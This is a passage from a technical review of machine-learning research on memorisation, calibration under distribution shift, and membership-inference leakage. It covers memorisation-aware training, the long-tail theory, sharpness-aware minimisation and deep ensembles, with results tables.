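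Invariance across the training domains guarantees nothing about a new domain without further assumptions. Wald and colleagues assume normally distributed features and a linear classifier. If there are $d$ spurious features and more than $2d$ sufficiently varied training domains (at least 21 for ten spurious features), a classifier calibrated in all of them must give every spurious feature zero weight, and so stays calibrated in any new domain of the same kind. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues describe their theory as motivation more than a full justification. Calibration alone doesn't ensure accuracy, because a model that always outputs the base rate is calibrated in every domain if that rate is the same everywhere.

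A network can memorise a finite training set. If it labels every training image correctly with a confidence near 1, it is calibrated on those images in every domain, whatever features it uses. Checking calibration across domains therefore requires held-out images, unless the network treats training and fresh images alike within every domain. A low overall membership advantage may not ensure this. Treating them alike can help to establish calibration across domains, which is one condition of Wald and colleagues' theorem, but the theorem also requires varied domains and a linear model.

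Wald and colleagues trained 300 models on coloured digits, 100 each with ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and their own method, CLOvE, which penalises calibration error in each training domain. Average expected calibration error on held-out data from the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the new domain. The correlation for IRM's penalty was −0.59. They also show that in a simplified version of this task, a classifier that still uses colour can have an IRM penalty of zero but not a CLOvE penalty of zero. The −0.92 correlation is so strong partly because the data were designed so that relying on colour causes both calibration errors in the training domains and low accuracy in the new one.

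They then tried several corrections on more realistic data. The methods in the first two rows below the uncorrected model apply a single increasing function to its outputs after training. One fits the function to all the domains pooled, and the other fits it to minimise the error in the worst domain. CLOvE instead retrains the top layers. The figures are accuracies for models that started from ordinary training.

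| Correction | Satellite images, worst unseen region | Tissue images, unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 66.7% |
| Fitted to pooled domains | 33.1% | 71.2% |
| Fitted to the worst domain | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| CLOvE | 44.2% | 75.8% |

On the satellite images, calibration that accounted for individual domains clearly improved accuracy, while pooled calibration had almost no effect. The tissue results are less certain because the uncorrected model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points over four runs, which is larger than the whole improvement. These main results measure accuracy on unseen domains, so they support a link between that accuracy and calibration on familiar domains, but they don't establish that the models' confidence stays reliable on unseen domains.

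## Memorised exceptions: when they hurt and when they help

On Waterbirds, Group DRO and deep feature reweighting made networks much more robust without making it harder to tell which images they were trained on. This is possible because the total amount of memorisation doesn't depend on which examples a network memorised or whether memorising them helped with anything else.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* proves that the average memorisation score over a training set equals the generalisation gap, apart from a tiny correction for training on one example fewer. A network with 100% accuracy on training data and 90% on fresh data therefore has an average score of about 0.10. For example, a tenth of its training examples might score 1 and the rest 0. Those memorised examples could be photographs of rare animals that help the network recognise other photographs of the same animals, or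 they could be exceptions to a bad rule.

### Exceptions to a misleading rule

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) analyse the bad rule with the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. The animal always matches the label. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches it in 90% of the training photographs but only 50% of the test photographs. The network learns the background sooner because it is the stronger signal. Each photograph also has random details that it shares with no other.

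Without the random details, the network first learns the background and classifies most photographs correctly. The remaining loss comes from cows on sand and camels on grass, and the network learns to recognise the animals because nothing else can reduce it.

The random details let the network memorise the exceptions instead. Suppose a linear classifier has learned to rely on the background, so it gives a photograph of a cow on sand a score of 4 in favour of "camel", and the photograph has 100 random details, each with a variance of 1. Adding 0.05 times those details to the classifier's weights moves this photograph's score by about 5 towards "cow", which corrects the error, but typically moves any other photograph's score by only about 0.5. Once the classifier has memorised every exception this way, its training loss is close to zero and nothing pushes it to learn about the animals.

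Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers with a very small weight penalty and a training set that grows without limit. In both cases the classifier gets every training example right. Without random details, it also classifies every fresh example by the reliable feature. With enough of them, and a strong enough misleading feature, its answers on fresh examples follow the misleading feature:

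$$\Pr\big(\hat{y}(x) = a\big) \to 1 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ outside the training set,}$$

where $a$ is the label that the background suggests. The classifier is then right on 90% of fresh photographs from the training distribution and 50% of the test photographs. It gets every new cow on sand wrong. If its confidence is also close to 100%, its ECE is about 0.10 on familiar data and 0.50 under shift, although Bayat and colleagues did not measure calibration.

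### Memorisation-aware training

To prevent this, Bayat and colleagues propose memorisation-aware training (MAT), which uses predictions from networks that never trained on the example in question:

1. Split the training data randomly in half and train a network on each half, in a way that encourages it to rely on misleading features.
2. Use each network to predict the labels of the half it did not see.
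3. Correct these held-out probabilities using a table of how often each predicted label goes with each true label.
4. Train the final network $f$ on all the data, adding the logarithm of the corrected probabilities $\bar{p}$ to its raw scores:

$$\text{loss} = \mathrm{CE}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x) + \log \bar{p}(\cdot \mid x)\big),\; y\Big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, and softmax is the usual conversion from raw scores to probabilities. If the held-out prediction for a cow on grass is 90% "cow", the shift alone brings the probability in the loss to 90%, so learning about grass would reduce the loss very little. If the held-out prediction for a cow on sand is only 10% "cow", the network's own scores must favour "cow" by 4.4 to reach 90% in the loss, which corresponds to a probability of 98.8% without the shift. Training is therefore driven mostly by examples where the background suggests the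 wrong label.

In a small experiment with logistic regression, Bayat and colleagues found that shifting the scores changed the final classifier. Giving these examples more weight in the loss, which would seem simpler, changed the path of training but not the final classifier.

The table compares MAT with ordinary training and Group DRO. Group DRO used a group label for every training example, whereas MAT used group labels only on the validation data, to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

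| Dataset | Average accuracy: ordinary | MAT | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary | Group DRO | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 90.4% | 72.6% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 92.4% | 47.2% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 79.4% | 67.9% | 73.4% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments | 83.1% | 84.3% | 69.5% | 73.8% | 74.0% |

MAT clearly improved on ordinary training, but most of its gains over Group DRO were small compared with the variation between runs. Two other methods scored higher on Waterbirds, at about 90.5%. Without group labels, even for validation, MAT reached 68.1% on CivilComments, compared with 67.2% for ordinary training and 72.2% for a method that guesses the groups and then applies Group DRO.

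There is less evidence that MAT works by reducing memorisation. Bayat and colleagues estimated each Waterbirds image's influence on its own prediction with TRAK, which approximates the effect of removing a training example without retraining from scratch. With ordinary training, the estimates were higher for birds on unusual backgrounds. With MAT, they were lower overall and similar across groups. Under Group DRO, Bayat and colleagues also found somewhat lower estimates for waterbirds on land, whereas Zhang, Pang and Mauw found higher memorisation scores for rare groups. Bayat and colleagues did not run a membership test, which would help to settle whether MAT networks memorise less.

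In experiments by Bayat and colleagues, memorisation hurt predictions in some cases but not in others. They trained three regression models on noisy labels until each had a training loss below 0.000001. The models differed only in the size of the random details attached to each input. With very small details, the model learned the true curve, used the details to memorise the noise in the labels, and predicted well on new inputs. With details ten times as large, it relied on them and learned the curve only partly. With no details, it had to bend the curve to pass through the noisy points, and it predicted badly. Because all three had near-zero training loss, that loss did not indicate which of them would generalise.

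### Why rare examples may need memorising

Memorisation may help when data contain many rare subgroups. For example, a training set of bird photographs may cover many species in many poses but include only one photograph of some combinations. Feldman assumes that a learner can't reliably label examples from such a subgroup without having seen one, and that the learner doesn't know in advance how common each subgroup is.

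Take a training set of 1,000 photographs with two possible labels, in which 200 photographs are the only ones of their kind. Suppose 100 of them come from kinds that make up 0.1% of all photographs each, and the other 100 from kinds that make up one in a million each. If the network memorises none of these labels and guesses instead, it loses accuracy on both:

$$100 \times 0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.05 \quad \text{and} \quad 100 \times 0.000001 \times 0.5 = 0.00005$$

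Almost all of the loss, 5 percentage points, comes from the more common kinds. But one photograph doesn't show whether its kind will turn up again, so to get the 5 points the network has to memorise all 200 labels, half of which are practically useless.

The general result is

$$\mathrm{err}(A) \ge \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}\big]$$

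Here $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error that any learner could achieve, a singleton is a training example that is the only one from its subgroup, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that appeared exactly once. In the example, $\tau_1$ is about 0.0005. Feldman also considers a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups, where the $i$-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the training examples are then singletons. With ten labels, a learner that does not fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%.

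Memorising a singleton's label is worthwhile even though it may be wrong, as long as it is more likely to be right than any other label. The argument depends on enough subgroups having a frequency of around one divided by the number of training examples. If every subgroup is either much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring the singletons barely reduces accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising many wrong labels can reduce accuracy, and that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

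Making a model's training data hard to recognise can therefore increase its errors on singletons. If a training method limits every example's memorisation score to 0.1, as sufficiently strict differential privacy does, and nothing else in the data predicts a singleton's label, the network will be wrong about at least 40% of singletons on average, compared with 50% if it guessed. In the example above, the network loses 4 of the 5 percentage points. A low average membership advantage doesn't force this loss, because a few examples can still have high scores.

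Fitting the training labels exactly isn't always best, even when the labels contain no errors. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study linear regression on inputs with one informative direction and many irrelevant ones. Suppose the informative direction has a variance of 100, there are 1,000 irrelevant directions with a variance of 1, and training takes a single step on one example whose label is 1. A step that fits this label exactly gives a test error of 0.83, hardly better than the 1 from always predicting 0. The best step size lowers the test error to 0.09, but the model then predicts 10 for its training example, a squared error of 81. A step large enough to make full use of the informative direction also gives more weight to the example's irrelevant details, which inflate the prediction on that example. The model generalises well without fitting its training data, but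 an attacker could still recognise the training example by its unusually high loss. One signal determines every label in this problem, so it has none of the rare subgroups that Feldman's argument requires.

### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang tested the long-tail argument by removing memorised images and retraining. On ImageNet, removing the training images with a memorisation score of at least 0.3, which made up 32% of the training set, reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of random images reduced it by 2.6 points. The memorised images were therefore more useful than randomly chosen ones, though they included mislabelled and ambiguous images.

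A second experiment gives stronger support because it traces the benefit to individual images. Feldman and Zhang define the influence of a training image on a test image as how much more likely a model is to classify the test image correctly when the training image is in the training set. They searched CIFAR-100 for same-class pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image, and found 1,015 pairs involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. Of these 888, 774 depended this strongly on only one training image.

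They then removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained:

| Test images | Full training set | Without the influential images |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.1% | 45.4% |

The 888 images account for 2.4 of the 2.5 percentage points lost overall. Memorising these training images therefore helped mostly by improving accuracy on a few similar test images, as the long-tail argument predicts.

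Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the dataset. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and a model in use would rarely be given a near-copy of its training data. However, more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these were similar photographs taken separately.

Far more training images were memorised than clearly helped with a test image. About 18,000 CIFAR-100 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, so at most 6% of them appear in the 1,015 pairs. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, likewise notes that not every memorised rare example has a significant effect on a test example. But the test set is too small to reveal every useful memorised example. A kind of image that occurs once in 50,000 images has only an 18% chance of appearing among 10,000 test images, and memorising an example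 of it might still help with later inputs.

Feldman and Zhang also trained only a new last layer on top of a network already trained on the whole training set. Just 38 images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, which suggests that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers. This may be why deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, left leakage on Waterbirds almost unchanged.

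They measured memorisation by retraining, which is more direct than Bayat and colleagues' estimates, but they did not run a membership attack or use a shifted test set.

### When the rare group becomes common

The two accounts give opposite predictions when a shift makes rare examples common. In the long-tail example, suppose the 100 kinds with a frequency of 0.1% rise to 0.5% each, so together they make up half of all photographs. Failing to memorise them then lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points instead of 5. In the example of cows and camels, the exceptions rise from 10% to 50% of photographs, and having memorised them doesn't help.

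The two cases differ in whether a memorised label carries over to other members of the subgroup. Feldman calls this coupling and gives it a strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the benefit of fitting the example. $\lambda$ is 1 if the network treats the memorised example and the rest of its subgroup alike. In Bayat and colleagues' theorem, $\lambda$ is 0 because the classifier gets the memorised exceptions right and all new ones wrong.

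Two networks can have the same average memorisation score and perform very differently after a shift. Suppose both are right on all their training data and 90% of fresh data, so each has an average score of 0.10. The first relies on the background and has memorised the exceptions. The second has memorised many rare kinds of image from one example each, gets new images of those kinds right, and fails only on kinds it has never seen. In each row of the table, half of the inputs come from the named group. The other half follow the background rule for the first network and keep the original mix for the second.

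| Network | Group that becomes common | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised exceptions to the background rule | Exceptions to the rule | 50% |
| Memorised rare kinds | Kinds seen once in training | 95% |
| Memorised rare kinds | Kinds never seen in training | 45% |

A membership test that checks only whether the answer is right has an advantage of 0.10 on both networks, so it can't predict these results. The memorisation score doesn't help either, because it measures how training on an example changes the model's prediction for that same example. Feldman and Zhang's influence measure is a better guide when applied to held-out examples from the group expected to become common.

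Their results suggest, as a rough estimate, that if images like the 888 in their pairs made up half of all inputs, removing the influential training images would lower accuracy by about 13 percentage points instead of 2.5. The drop in real use would probably be smaller, because of the near-duplicates. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples may also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

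### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Forgetting unusual examples might still help a model to flag inputs unlike its training data. *Unleashing Mask* (2023) tracked this ability as an image classifier trained, using three datasets of unfamiliar images, and found that detection was better partway through training than at the end. By epoch 60 the training loss was already fairly small and detection was satisfactory. The images the network learned later were much more atypical, and *Unleashing Mask* proposes that learning them may impair detection. The timing fits this explanation, but other things also change late in training, including the network's confidence on ordinary images. The evidence for memorisation is also indirect, since it rests on when the network learned an image and how unusual the image looks.

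Du, Jia and Song (2019) used private training to make a network ignore unusual examples (*Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*). They trained autoencoders, which compress and then reconstruct images, and treated a high reconstruction error as a sign that an image was unfamiliar. The training set was 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with 0.1% to 10% replaced by letters. The task was to pick out 1,000 new letters among 10,000 new digits.

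The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 for perfect detection and about 9 for guessing. The noise level is the amount of noise that DP-SGD adds to the gradients.

| Letters in the training data | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Noise 1 | Noise 10 | Noise 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 92.1 |
| 0.5% | 98.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 90.8 |
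| 5% | 88.2 | 87.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 91.6 |
| 10% | 68.1 | 74.7 | 80.1 | 97.5 | 90.3 |

With 10% letters, private training raised the score from 68.1 to 97.5. With 0.1% letters, ordinary training already worked almost perfectly, and heavy noise made detection worse. Du and colleagues also report much better anomaly detection in computer system logs.

Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much higher the loss is on outliers than on normal data. It assumes losses between 0 and 1, and that private training approaches the best possible model as data accumulate. With $c$ outliers among the training data, the bound holds with probability at least $1 - \beta$:

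$$\text{difference} \ge T - 2\left(\xi + \sqrt{\frac{n\,(e^{\epsilon} - 1 + \delta_0)^2}{2} \ln\frac{2}{\beta}} + e^{c\epsilon} - 1 + c\,e^{c\epsilon}\delta_0\right)$$

$T$ is how much worse the best possible model does on outliers, $n$ is the number of normal training examples, and $\xi$ is the error from limited data and privacy noise. Stricter privacy shrinks the other terms but increases $\xi$, so a moderate amount of noise works best.

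The theorem can't explain the largest improvement. At 10% contamination there are 6,000 letters, and the term $e^{c\epsilon} - 1$ alone makes the bound useless unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00007. The improvement also doesn't seem to come from forgetting individual images. The ordinary network scored 72.2 at detecting the letters in its own training data and 68.1 at detecting new ones. If it had memorised particular letters, they should have been harder to detect than new ones. It had more likely learned to reconstruct letters in general, as a minority group, and training with noise prevented this. Du and colleagues inferred the forgetting from better detection, without testing membership.

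A network that detects letters better also reconstructs them worse. This is useful if letters are contamination to be caught, but if they became a normal part of the input, the network would handle them badly.

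## Sharpness-aware training and deep ensembles

Sharpness-aware minimisation and deep ensembles usually raise test accuracy, but they also make membership tests more successful. A model can therefore get better at predicting on new inputs even as its training examples become easier to recognise. The evidence on whether these methods also improve calibration and out-of-distribution accuracy comes from different experiments.

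### Training towards flat minima

Ordinary training looks for parameters with a low loss on the training data. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \varepsilon)$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the parameters and $\rho$ the size of the largest change considered. Suppose one setting of the parameters has a loss of 0.01, but a small change can raise it to 0.60. Another has a loss of 0.03, and no change of that size raises it above 0.08. Ordinary training favours the first setting, a sharp minimum, and SAM favours the second, a flat one.

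Finding the worst nearby change exactly is too expensive, so SAM approximates it in two steps:

$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta + \rho\, \frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \gamma\, \nabla L(\tilde{\theta})$$

Sharpness-aware minimization moves the parameters uphill on the loss by a distance $\rho$, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters with step size $\gamma$. This needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Flat minima are often associated with better test accuracy, although researchers still dispute how general the link is.

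### More accurate and easier to attack

Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) compared SAM with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*. For each dataset, they split the data in half at random 256 times, trained a network on one half each time, and attacked some of the networks using the others as shadow models. The table gives their results for the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which compares the attacked network's confidence on each example with the confidence of models trained with and without that example. The last two columns give the share of training examples the attack identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

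| Dataset | Test accuracy: SGD | SAM | AUC: SGD | SAM | Members caught: SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 93.1% | 0.730 | 0.764 | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 69.1% | 0.926 | 0.937 | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| Purchase, 100 labels | 76.5% | 77.4% | 0.689 | 0.702 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Texas hospital stays | 46.9% | 49.2% | 0.808 | 0.816 | 6.9% | 8.2% |

SAM was more accurate and leaked more on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, its test error was about a tenth lower, but the attack identified over 40% more members. RMIA, a second attack that uses shadow models, gave the same ranking except for a tiny reversal on the hospital data at the lowest false positive rate. The differences on the shopping data are so small that they might not replicate.

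Two other methods designed to find flat minima also raised both accuracy and leakage in most of Kim and colleagues' comparisons. Kim and colleagues then built an optimiser to find sharp minima. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell from 96.0% to 92.9%, and a confidence threshold classified members and non-members correctly 52.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for SGD. This supports a link between flatness and leakage, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison with SAM, because an optimiser that raises the loss around its solution may also fit the training data less closely. That would make members harder to identify whether or not sharpness matters.

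### Less extreme confidence on unseen examples

Kim and colleagues noticed that SGD networks gave extremely high confidence to more unseen examples than SAM networks did, both when they were right and when they were wrong. An attacker who flags everything above a confidence of, say, 0.92 as training data will wrongly flag all of these examples. The attacker makes fewer of these errors on SAM networks. Hintersdorf and colleagues described the same effect, in which overconfidence on unseen data protects the training data. Less extreme confidence on unseen data can therefore improve calibration and also help an attacker.

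Kim and colleagues analyse this with a linear model that has many more parameters than training examples. Many settings of the parameters then fit every training label exactly, and the theory compares two ways of choosing among them:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \theta^{\top} G\, \theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad X\theta = y$$

Here $X$ holds the training inputs and $y$ their labels. For SGD, $G$ is the identity matrix, so SGD finds the solution with the smallest weights. For SAM, $G = I + \eta \Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs and $\eta$ is a small positive number. The added term penalizes large weights in the directions in which the inputs vary most.

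Both solutions give the same outputs on members. On unseen inputs, outputs are normally distributed around zero, the decision boundary, and Kim and colleagues prove that their variance is smaller for SAM. Suppose every member's output is at least 3 away from zero, and the attacker flags any input that meets this threshold as a member. If SAM reduces the standard deviation on unseen inputs from 3 to 2, the share of them wrongly flagged falls from 32% to 13%. The attacker still catches every member, so the advantage rises from 0.68 to 0.87.

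The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, an exact fit to the training labels, a small enough $\eta$ and some technical conditions on the ordinary solution. It treats classification as regression towards large positive or negative targets, and models SAM as a change in the penalty without following its actual steps.

The theorem concerns how much one model's output varies between examples, but LiRA depends on how much the output for one example varies between models. To extend the theorem to LiRA, Kim and colleagues assume that the output for each unseen example also centres on zero across models and varies less under SAM. But networks can usually label a plain photograph of a horse correctly without having trained on it, so their outputs for that photograph do not centre on zero, the decision boundary. The measured LiRA results are therefore better evidence than the theorem for the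 claim that SAM leaks more in practice.

### Which examples SAM memorises

Kim and colleagues also estimated memorisation scores for SAM on CIFAR-100 and compared them with Feldman and Zhang's published scores for SGD. Fewer images had scores near zero under SAM, and many images with low scores under SGD had somewhat higher ones under SAM. The tiger images whose scores rose in this way were mostly clear but unusual photographs, such as close-ups of heads or tigers in water. Images with odd, unrepeatable details, such as a tiger with shiny paws against a black background, tended to have high scores under both methods.

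Influence scores, which measure how much a training image helps with a particular test image, support the same conclusion. Within each narrow range of memorisation scores, Kim and colleagues selected the 20 training images with the most influence on a test image. Under SGD, mainly the most heavily memorised images had strong influence. Under SAM, images with memorisation scores between about 0.6 and 0.85 also did.

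To see which predictions improved, they grouped the test images by how evenly influence was spread over the 500 training images of the same class. They measured this with entropy, which is 0 when one training image has all the influence and about 6.2 when all 500 share it equally. SAM did much better than SGD on the roughly 1,900 test images that depended on a few training images, but SGD was very slightly better on the roughly 2,150 that no single training image affected. This fits Feldman's argument that memorising rare examples helps with others of the same kind.

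The claim that SAM memorises more overall is less secure. Because the average memorisation score almost equals the generalisation gap, a higher average for SAM would require a larger gap. SAM had higher test accuracy, so its gap could be larger only if its training accuracy were higher by an even greater amount. Networks that already label nearly all their training data correctly have little room for such an increase. The two sets of networks did not come from one matched experiment, so differences between Kim and colleagues' set-up and Feldman and Zhang's may explain part of the result.

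The LiRA comparison doesn't have this problem, and it doesn't require higher memorisation scores, because LiRA also responds to changes in confidence.

### SAM's calibration and accuracy under shift

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, give a reason to expect that SAM reduces overconfidence. Let $p$ be the probability that a network gives to the correct label of a training example, and $\tilde{p}$ the probability after SAM's uphill move. If the loss does not curve downwards too strongly along the way, then for a batch of one example

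$$\tilde{p} \le e^{-\rho \lVert g \rVert / 2}\, p$$

where $g$ is the gradient. With $p = 0.95$ and $\rho \lVert g \rVert = 0.2$, $\tilde{p}$ is at most 0.86. Tan and colleagues then prove that

$$L(\tilde{\theta}) \ge L(\theta) - \lambda H(p) + H(\tilde{p}), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1 - \tilde{p}}{1 - p} > 1$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. The term $-\lambda H(p)$ is lower when $p$ is further from 0 and 1, so it acts as a reward for less extreme confidence. But the right-hand side is only a lower bound on the loss that SAM minimises, and reducing a quantity need not reduce its lower bound. The result makes the effect plausible without proving it.

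This effect would also limit confidence on training examples, but Kim and colleagues' linear model keeps that confidence fixed. Both accounts can be right if confidence falls more on unseen examples than on training examples.

Tan and colleagues trained a ResNet and two vision transformers on ImageNet and tested them on clean photographs and on copies with motion blur, defocus blur or impulse noise. The baseline was a standard optimiser, SGD for the ResNet and AdamW for the transformers. The figures for corrupted images below are averages over the three corruptions, each at five levels of severity.

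| Network and training | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, baseline | 77.0% | 0.034 | 32.6% | 0.098 |
| ResNet-50, SAM | 77.3% | 0.015 | 33.9% | 0.052 |
| ViT-S/32, baseline | 65.0% | 0.091 | 31.0% | 0.155 |
| ViT-S/32, SAM | 69.2% | 0.030 | 35.8% | 0.058 |
| ViT-S/16, baseline | 71.4% | 0.097 | 32.4% | 0.150 |
| ViT-S/16, SAM | 75.4% | 0.018 | 37.1% | 0.038 |

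SAM improved all four measurements for every network. On corrupted images, calibration improved much more than accuracy, which stayed below 40%. For ViT-S/32, ECE on these images fell by nearly 10 percentage points, while accuracy rose by about 5. If that network was overconfident throughout, about half of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy and half from lower confidence.

On clean images, temperature scaling reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's ECE from 0.034 to 0.018, close to the 0.015 that SAM achieved alone. Temperature scaling doesn't change what the full list of probabilities reveals about membership, so a developer who only needs calibration on familiar data may be able to get most of SAM's calibration benefit without its extra leakage.

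Schapiro and Zhao (2024) tested other kinds of shift in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They compared SAM with Adam, a standard optimiser, by training small networks on one source of data and testing them on another.

| Shift between training and test data | Adam | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 60 degrees | 25.3% | 26.1% |
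| Digits with all pixel values raised | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| Forest plots at a different distance from water | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| School portraits from a later period | 86.4% | 87.8% |

Schapiro and Zhao report an average improvement of 4.76% relative to Adam's accuracy. The average is 3.4 percentage points, and the digits with raised pixel values account for most of it. Both methods failed almost completely on rotated digits, where the difference between them was smaller than the variation between runs.

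Schapiro and Zhao also list different learning rates, 0.01 for SAM and 0.001 for Adam alone, which may account for some of the difference in results. The ImageNet results are stronger evidence for SAM, though they cover only artificial corruptions.

### How averaging exposes members

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data, starting from different random parameters. For each input, it averages the networks' probabilities for each label and predicts the label with the highest average.

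Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu (2021), in *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble*, explain the leakage by splitting this average. If $c$ of $n$ networks classify an input correctly, the average probability of the correct label is

$$\bar{p} = \frac{c}{n}\, p_{\text{right}} + \frac{n - c}{n}\, p_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $p_{\text{right}}$ is the average probability of that label among the networks that are right, and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average among those that are wrong. Take ten networks that are always 95% confident. All ten have learned the label of a training photograph, so the ensemble gives it 0.95. On an unseen photograph, suppose eight networks are right and the other two give the correct label only 0.03. The ensemble gives it

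$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.03 = 0.766$$

An attacker who sees one network's confidence can't tell the training photograph from the unseen one, because the confidence is 0.95 on both. The ensemble is less confident on the unseen photograph, so the attacker can separate the two with a threshold of 0.9. The lower confidence is also more realistic, since a network picked at random would be right about the unseen photograph only 80% of the time.

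Rezaei and colleagues confirmed that agreement among the networks was the main cause of the difference in confidence between training and test images. When they compared training and test images on which the same number of networks were right, confidence was nearly the same for both. The difference appeared when they pooled all the images, because more networks were right about the training images.

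The effect of ensembling therefore depends on how often the networks disagree. On census records, hospital records and plain handwritten digits, they rarely disagreed, and ensembling barely changed either accuracy or leakage. On most of the other datasets, it raised both. It often also reduced the gap between training and test accuracy, which weakened an attack based only on correctness, even though attacks based on confidence became stronger.

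However, one attack usually became less successful as the number of networks grew. This attack randomly alters an input and counts how often the predicted label changes. Rezaei and colleagues attribute the decline to ensembles being more stable around all inputs.

### Defences for ensembles

The next table shows the share of training examples that the attack identifies on AlexNet, an older image network, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. To account for each example's difficulty, the attack takes the target model's confidence on that example and subtracts the average confidence of models trained without it. Every row except the first is for ten networks.

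| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, no defence | 0.78% | 0.54% |
| Ensemble, no defence | 6.56% | 5.10% |
| Each network trained on a random sample | 1.72% | 4.52% |
| Each network trained on a separate part of the data | 6.77% | 5.84% |
| L2 regularisation | 3.10% | 4.47% |
| DP-SGD, $\epsilon$ about 3 to 5 | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| Maximum agreed confidence | 0.19% | 0.13% |

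None of the defences that change training removed the trade-off between accuracy and leakage. DP-SGD removed nearly all the leakage that this attack could detect, but greatly reduced accuracy. L2 regularisation sometimes gave an ensemble that was both more accurate and harder to attack than an ordinary one, but adding more regularised networks still raised accuracy and leakage together. With early stopping, an ensemble of barely trained networks leaked less than one fully trained network but was slightly less accurate.

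The last row is Rezaei and colleagues' proposal, which changes only how the ensemble reports its confidence. The ensemble still averages the probabilities to choose the label, so accuracy stays the same, but it reports the highest confidence among the networks that chose that label. In the example above, both photographs would get 0.95, and the attacker would learn nothing from it.

This hides the disagreement between the networks, which had made the ensemble's confidence more realistic. The reported confidence is nearly always higher than the average, so the method will make an overconfident ensemble more overconfident. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that its value for estimating confidence needs further study. They found that its reported confidence differed from the ordinary ensemble's by an average of 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 on CIFAR-100, but this difference does not measure calibration.

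If the method hides membership completely, some miscalibration is unavoidable. The ensemble is equally confident on training and unseen data but more accurate on its training data, so its confidence can't match its accuracy on both.

The protection also disappears if an attacker can query the networks separately, since the attacker can then compute the average. It may be incomplete even without that access. For one class of CIFAR-10, Rezaei and colleagues measured how much the distribution of confidence differed between training and test images, with 0 meaning identical. The value was 0.23 for a single ResNet-20, 0.30 for an ordinary ensemble and 0.26 for their method.

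### Ensembles on corrupted and unfamiliar images

The best-known evidence that ensembles help under shift comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on 16 kinds of distortion at five levels of intensity. They compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks, temperature scaling and several methods that average over uncertain parameters.

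All the methods became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion grew. Ensembles had the highest accuracy under shift on both datasets. Several methods had similarly low ECE when the distortion was mild, but ensembles had the lowest when it was severe. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, worked well for small distortions, but its ECE rose sharply for large ones.

Size alone does not explain the benefit of ensembles. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, it did no better under moderate or strong distortion. An ensemble of five networks achieved most of the gain, which continued to grow slowly up to 50 networks.

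The ranking was different on handwritten digits, so ensembles are not the best choice for every task. A method that learns a probability distribution for each weight had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, but clearly the best Brier score once the digits were strongly rotated or moved.

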